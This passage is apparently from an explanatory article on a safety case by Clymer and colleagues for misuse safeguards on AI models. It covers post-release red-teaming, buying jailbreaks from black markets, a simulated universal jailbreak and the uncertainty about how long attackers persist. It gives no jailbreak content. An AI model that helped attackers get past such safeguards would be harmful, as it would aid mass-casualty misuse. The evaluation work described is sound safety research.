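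For that reason, the developer in the example keeps testing after release and buys jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, a month was fast enough, because each attempt took so long that the annual risk didn't cross the limit for three months.

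### Where the safety case is weakest

The method's main advantage is that it requires a developer to state the assumptions behind its confidence. Some of these are very uncertain, and the most uncertain is probably how long attackers persist. If 20% of attackers, instead of 10%, would keep trying for 200 days, the protected assistant in the illustration would add 160 deaths a year instead of 60. The test results would be the same in both cases, because no red team can measure the patience of people planning a mass killing, so the number has to come from expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more useful than no model.

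The month-long response is another weak point. It works against biological projects that take months, but not against attacks that need only a few answers or a few hours, as many cyberattacks do. Clymer and colleagues say their case is hard to make for such threats and leave them as an open problem.

Their simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. But news that a model's safeguards have failed might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The estimate would then be too low when the developer most needs it.

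The restriction to novices leaves out organized groups, which may be more patient and better at evading safeguards. Even novices may be able to buy good jailbreaks, since FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,000 for the best-defended models is less than half of the novice's budget. The developer has to show separately that stronger attackers don't need the assistant, or that its safeguards also work against them.

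Existing practice falls short of the example. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside assessment of safeguards against biological misuse, credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their safeguards are fairly robust, but not with a full safety case. It found that Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about safeguards. Without waiting for better estimates, a developer could publish its testers' curves and the risk they imply under several assumptions about attackers' persistence. Outsiders who disagreed with those assumptions could then substitute their own.
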